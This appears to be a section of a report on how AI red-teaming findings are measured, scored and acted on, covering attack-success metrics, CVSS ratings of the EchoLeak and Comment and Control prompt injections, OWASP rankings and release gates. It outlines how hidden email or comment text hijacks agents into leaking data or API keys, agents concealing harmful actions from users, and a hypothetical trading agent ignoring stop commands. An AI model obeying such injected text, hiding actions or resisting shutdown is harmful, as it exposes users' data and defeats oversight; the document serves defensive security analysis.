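An attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then choose whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 per cent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8 per cent. Counting all attempts is better for estimating an attacker's effort, but a reader who doesn't know about this choice could easily misread a comparison with another study.

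They also required most attacks to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, for a final rate of 8.5 per cent. Requiring concealment is reasonable when the user could still undo the attack, but if the agent has already sent the user's mail to a stranger, telling the user afterwards doesn't reverse the harm.

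Blocked attacks are similarly hard to count. If the mail server stops a message that the hijacked email assistant tries to send, the attack would count as a success in a test of the model but as a failure in a test of the product.

Judging harmful text is harder still. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Attack success rates appeared in 66 of them, but only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated judge to decide. Some of these judges only look for refusal phrases, while others are classifiers trained on a list of harms or language models given scoring instructions.

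Wan and colleagues tested how much the measured success rate depends on the judge by giving the same responses to eight automated judges. The responses came from attacks on two of Meta's older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests for each. One attack adds computer-generated text to a request. Its success rate against Llama 3 ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge. Wan also labelled the responses by hand and found a rate of 5.0 per cent.

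Two of the judges gave opposite results for which model was weaker. A classifier from the HarmBench project found more successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.4 per cent, against 1.9 for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool found more on Llama 3 (7.7 per cent, against 3.5 for Llama 2). Wan's own labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed many Llama 3 responses containing fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that Wan considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. These flagged refusals seem to be mistakes caused by judging a response without the request that led to it.

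Other disagreements were about the meaning of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as parody. The model had done what the user asked, but it's hard to imagine the story deceiving anyone. Wan and colleagues distinguish between following a harmful instruction and producing something that could cause harm, and found that judges weigh the two differently.

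The score cutoff for counting an attack as successful can change the measured success rate. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent.

The study is small. It used two old models and English requests, and one person supplied all the human labels. The judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses from this attack and unanimously accepted 10, so they disagreed about only 112. When Wan and colleagues compared the attack with a far stronger one, which alters the model itself so that it stops refusing, all eight judges scored the stronger attack much higher. A gap of 60 percentage points will probably remain if the judge changes, but the gap of two or three points that often separates competing models may not.

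### Likelihood without damage

Even a carefully measured success rate shows only how likely an attack is to work under the test conditions, not how much damage it would do. A team that sorted its findings by success rate would address the attack that produces a vicious note to a colleague before the one that steals private mail.

An average success rate over many scenarios doesn't show how severe the successful attacks were. In Anthropic's September test of agents that use a web browser, 2.64 per cent of attacks on Fable 5.1 worked without the special safeguards. Anthropic's staff checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Attacks that emptied bank accounts could have produced the same rate, so a reader would need the list of scenarios to judge the severity.

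Readers can also easily overrate a rate of zero. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented in June on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. By a statistical rule of thumb, 6,000 independent failures suggest a true rate below about 0.05 per cent, but only for attacks like those that people tried. Willison accepted that developers had made injection much harder, but said that someone with a more sophisticated method might still succeed. He advised against using such a system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

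## What ratings of real flaws show and what they lead to

When a flaw becomes public, the vendor, a government database and the person who found it may all rate it differently. These differences matter because many organisations use the rating to decide whether to delay a release, restrict an agent or leave the flaw for later. One well-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw that affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files.

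### EchoLeak's two scores

An EchoLeak attacker needed no account and no click from the victim. They could email an employee hidden instructions, which Copilot would follow if it later used that email while helping the employee. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attack could expose chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, says that customers did not need to do anything and that Microsoft issued the CVE only for transparency.

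Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, which is Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is High. GCVE (2025), a public copy of the record, includes both vectors. They agree that the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They differ on two questions, and the CVSS 3.1 formula gives these scores for the four possible combinations of answers:

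| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 7.5 High (the NVD's answers) |
| No | Low | 8.2 High |
| Yes | None | 8.6 High |
| Yes | Low | 9.3 Critical (Microsoft's answers) |

So EchoLeak is Critical only if Microsoft is right on both questions. Neither vector comes with an explanation, but the two sides could agree on every fact of the attack and still score it differently. The rating for whether the damage spreads depends on whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system or two. The integrity rating depends on whether an outsider had to change some data or only control what Copilot did. Microsoft's answer on integrity seems easier to defend, since integrity normally includes control over what a system does.

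The disagreement between the two scores did not affect the repair, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw before publishing its score on 11 June 2025. The NVD added its score on 10 July, according to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The disagreement could still affect a company that handles Critical and High flaws differently, because its response would depend on which score its software imported.

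### One flaw at three levels

Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53774, in August 2025. It affected Business Chat, the part of Copilot that answers questions about a company's data, and could expose information to an attacker who had no privileges and needed no click. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists Microsoft's severity rating as Critical but the CVSS score as 7.5 (only High). *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a score of 6.5 (Medium).

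The gap between Critical and High comes from differences between the scales. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that exposes data without changing anything or affecting another system cannot score above 7.5, which is High, no matter how much data it exposes. Microsoft's AI table rates data theft as Critical if it happens without the user clicking anything, so both ratings can be correct under their own rules. The same CVSS ceiling applies to flaws that only allow tampering. Intruder lists a 2026 Copilot flaw that let an outsider tamper with data, and it also scores 7.5, with a high loss of integrity as its only rated impact.

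The disagreement over the 6.5 rating may be partly clerical. The vector on STAR Labs' page records a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, but the written answers below it give Low for both, which would produce a 6.5. Someone may have revised the rating without updating every copy.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. It affected GitHub's Copilot Agent, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three can run inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when somebody proposes a change to a software project or comments on it.

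securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) explains that the attacker only had to write something on the project's page, because the title of a proposed change, a bug report or a comment went into the agent's prompt. The agent also had access to the project's secrets and tools. In the demonstration on Anthropic's product, the agent posted its own API key, the credential that lets it use Anthropic's service, as a comment. This is tool misuse, but it also involves a deployment fault, because the project's settings gave the same job both text from strangers and access to secrets.

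Anthropic rated the flaw 9.3 and later raised the score to 9.4, according to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted. It told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one program used in the attack, added security advice to the documentation and paid a reward of $100. A $100 reward is hard to reconcile with a Critical score, unless Anthropic thought that the damage would be severe but that customers should not have exposed the product to such an attack.

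That disagreement is about deployment. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub withholds secrets by default from some jobs that outsiders can trigger. The danger therefore depends partly on how each project has set up its jobs. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a project that accepts changes only from its own staff, but it is less convincing for public projects. People use a security review tool to check code they don't fully trust, so hostile text should be expected.

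The NVD gave no rating because none of the three products received a CVE for this attack. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that all three vendors paid rewards but published no advisories.

### A report that Microsoft rejected

Anthropic accepted Guan's report despite disagreeing about the product's purpose. Microsoft, by contrast, declined to treat John Russell's four findings about Copilot's system prompt and related behaviour as vulnerabilities because the effects stayed within his own session. Russell objected that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, since Claude had refused the same inputs.

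Russell and Microsoft disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability, not about what Copilot had done. Russell doesn't really answer Microsoft's argument, because the fact that a company could prevent something doesn't make it harmful. A better argument would have been that the prompt contained something worth protecting.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models replaces "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else in the prompt that the user can't see. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the severity of an exposure ranges from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the exposed material. OWASP also tells developers to assume that users can discover the hidden text, so it partly agrees with Microsoft that developers shouldn't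 rely on keeping it secret.

### What OWASP learned from 6,639 records

Public cases are a selected sample. Researchers tend to choose well-known products, and private red teams seldom publish what they find. Microsoft promises CVEs for cloud flaws only if they are critical, so someone who read only those records would conclude that nearly all of Copilot's flaws are severe. Comment and Control is missing from the CVE records. These cases are useful for studying how people disagree, but they can't show how common or serious AI flaws are in general.

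A larger collection of records can help with part of this problem. Until 2026, OWASP based its Top 10 for language model applications on practitioners' votes. For the August 2026 edition, it also compared the votes with records of real cases. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents, but ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports details from Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project. His team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort into categories.

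The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders worried that one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The two sources agreed on some risks and differed sharply on others:

| Risk | Vote compared with incident data | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the data | 1 | 1 |
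| Disclosure of sensitive information | Close agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top in the data | 9 | 7 |

The data were most useful on misinformation, meaning false output credible enough to influence a decision or an agent's next action. Practitioners had underrated it. A security team may overlook such failures because they often involve no attacker, but an agent that acts on a false answer can still delete the wrong file. Misinformation moved only from ninth to seventh, although it had the widest gap between the vote and the data.

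OWASP ranks prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, despite few recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The low count could also mean that prompt injection does less damage than practitioners fear, and OWASP would need figures on blocked attacks to tell these explanations apart. OWASP treats the low count as compatible with ranking prompt injection first, though a high count would also have supported that rank.

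Recording practices may also lower the count. When a vendor issues no CVE, as with Comment and Control, the prompt injection stays out of the vulnerability databases. EchoLeak has a CVE, but it is listed as an information disclosure vulnerability in the title and as "Ai command injection" in the description, so a classifier could reasonably sort it by the damage or by the attacker's method. It would also be odd to call EchoLeak an incident, since nobody is known to have used it against a real victim. Adding counts from vulnerability databases, which record weaknesses, to counts from a database of harms, which records events, gives a total that is hard to interpret.

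It is also unclear how OWASP combined the vote with the data. If it had averaged the two rankings, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data would have had an average rank of at least 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked second in both, would then have ranked above it. OWASP must therefore have used a more detailed measure than rank, such as each risk's share of the votes.

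A red team can use a ranking of risks to decide what to test first, but it could not judge the severity of its own finding from even a perfect ranking. Frequent incidents can each do little damage, and the email assistant's owner needs to know what a stranger can do to this particular product.

### Unpatchable weaknesses and individual exploits

A rating usually leads first to a repair. For ordinary software this often means changing a few lines of code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool classifiers, but they have made little progress in preventing these attacks. Prompt injection may be similarly hard to prevent. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the Top 10 began, his group thought developers could largely avoid it with enough care, as they can with SQL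 injection. He now considers it unavoidable.

Conventional security has a few weaknesses like this too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a group of flaws in computer processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure but too widespread to replace. The industry patches specific attacks when it can, makes other attacks more expensive and adds several layers of defence.

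Sinha and colleagues therefore propose that red teams treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security already makes this distinction. A CWE entry describes a type of weakness that occurs in many products, while a CVE identifies one vulnerability in one of them. Under the proposal, prompt injection would be a class and EchoLeak an instance of it, so Microsoft could close EchoLeak without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

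The later history of Copilot supports the proposal. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and researchers then found Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. An owner who tracked the class as well as the individual flaws would have seen the same weakness return by different routes, rather than just a series of successful repairs, and might have decided to limit what Copilot could read or send.

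Distinguishing a class of flaw from an instance also helps with rating severity, because severity varies within a class. The damage from a prompt injection, for example, depends on what the product can access. A team can rate the instance by the damage it does and use the class to decide how to design the product.

In practice, the boundaries are often unclear. Comment and Control used one method against three companies' products, which could count as one vulnerability or three. Changing a few words of a blocked attack might produce a new instance or just another copy. Even choosing the class can be difficult. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the EchoLeak record moved in February 2026 from the command injection class to the broader injection class. Neither class is specific to language models, so a search for either will also return many flaws unrelated to AI.

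### Restricting the agent and testing again

If the owner can't repair the model, a high rating may lead to restrictions on what the agent can do. After Comment and Control, Anthropic stopped its agent from using one program. That blocked the demonstrated route, but an attacker might still get the same secrets with another program. Removing the secrets from the job would leave a hijacked agent much less to steal.

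Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, argues for restrictions of this second kind in ReversingLabs' article. He wants an agent's credentials to give it access only to what it needs, to expire quickly and to be easy to revoke. An attack that could have exposed a whole database might then expose a single record. The owner can set these limits precisely, even though nobody can predict exactly what the model will do.

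Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objects that security staff will respond by adding more approval steps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs on every run. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, and he thinks an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses. This is a good argument for monitoring and for leaving an agent free to do work that people can easily undo, but it doesn't justify giving the email assistant unlimited access to mail, because detecting a theft quickly does not get the messages back.

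Sometimes the only safe restriction is to stop the agent. In the AIVSS document, OWASP warns against relying on shutdown commands that the agent can ignore. In its hypothetical example, a trading agent misreads an instruction and keeps making risky trades after staff tell it to stop, so they have to disconnect it from the network. An owner who plans to switch off the agent in response to a Critical finding should test beforehand that the shutdown method works.

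The team then has to test the repaired system again. An attack that used to work once in fifty tries may fail many times by chance, so a tester needs about 150 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate has fallen. The tester also has to vary the wording and the route, because the repair may have blocked only the exact message in the report. Microsoft's two fixes for the self-copying Word document, for example, apparently left its underlying flaw open.

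### Decisions without a score

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. An organisation answers a few questions in order, and its answers lead to a decision. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the method, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a version with four possible decisions: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means dealing with the flaw in the normal course of updates, and Act means doing so as soon as possible.

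CISA publishes answers to three of the questions for many CVEs. Its answers for EchoLeak, as recorded by GCVE, are:

| Question | CISA's answer |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | None |
| Could an attacker automate the attack? | Yes |
| How much control or information does the attacker gain? | Total |

An organisation also has to consider how much its own work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. A hospital that gives Copilot access to patient correspondence could therefore decide differently from a shop that uses Copilot to write advertisements, even though both start with the same three answers.

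The tree has some advantages over a formula. It ends in an action, not a number that someone has to translate into an action. One of its questions is about exploitation, which barely changes an AIVSS score. A changed answer also matters only if it changes the decision, whereas in a formula a minor disagreement may change the score and sometimes the level.

Assessors can still disagree about the answers. OpenCVE's log shows that CISA first rated EchoLeak's impact as partial, on 11 June 2025. Three days later, CISA changed the rating to total without publishing a reason. The questions also don't cover how often an attack works. An attacker can easily automate sending hidden instructions that succeed in one email out of fifty, but whether that counts as reliable automation is debatable.

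The answer to whether a flaw has been exploited can go out of date, and for a cloud service it depends heavily on the vendor, which has most of the relevant logs. Forecasts have a similar problem. EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that someone will observe attacks on a vulnerability in the next 30 days, gave EchoLeak about 0.1 per cent in July 2025. By 16 November 2026 the estimate had risen to 7.2 per cent, higher than for about 94 per cent of other vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year and a half earlier. A security team that sorted its work by this figure would put EchoLeak ahead of flaws it could still act on.

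### Release gates

A *release gate* is a rule that blocks a product's release until it meets certain conditions, such as having no open Critical findings. OWASP includes release gates and approval mechanisms in its guide to using AIVSS. It also expects scores to inform decisions about whether to keep using a deployed agent, limit its features or discontinue it. Such decisions matter for flaws like EchoLeak, which outsiders found after Microsoft had released the product.

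When a release depends on a score threshold, a small difference in rating can decide whether the system launches. Suppose the email assistant's owner refuses to release it with an open flaw that scores 9.0 or more, and the red team finds an equivalent of EchoLeak. The launch would stop if the team scored the flaw with Microsoft's answers but go ahead with the NVD's, although the flaw would let a stranger steal the same mail under either score.

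AIVSS caps scores so that a finding with strong mitigation can never stop a launch at a gate for High and Critical flaws. Whoever judges the mitigation therefore decides, in effect, whether a flaw can block the launch. That person should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. OWASP says organisations should define who is responsible for scoring, which would help if they choose someone outside the product team.

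A gate based only on scores can also be too strict. The owner could remove the assistant's permission to send mail and release the rest of the product while engineers work on the flaw. This is possible only if the rule allows limited releases and the team scores the limited version separately.

### Telling customers and other vendors

A rating can also determine who learns about a flaw, as it does under Microsoft's policy of issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* is a public record of a cloud flaw from 2026. In this record, as in the one for EchoLeak, Microsoft tells customers that they don't need to take any action.

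The policy makes Microsoft's repairs easier for outsiders to study, but severity is a poor guide to whether customers need a warning. Anyone could read an official record of EchoLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed. Projects exposed to Comment and Control may have needed to change their settings or remove secrets, yet their owners received no advisory and had to notice the new documentation or read about Guan's work elsewhere. It would make more sense to base disclosure first on whether customers have to act.

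Deciding when to publish a weakness is harder if it can't be fully repaired. Publishing early lets customers protect themselves, but it also gives attackers a method that may work on other products. Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable weaknesses to need coordination among more organisations and longer delays before publication. They are especially concerned about models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

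A longer delay is easiest to justify if the vendor uses it to restrict the product or warn affected customers privately. Without such steps, customers remain exposed without knowing it, and another researcher or a criminal may find the same flaw in the meantime. No single vendor could have set the timetable for Comment and Control, because details of the attack on one product would have helped people attack the other two.
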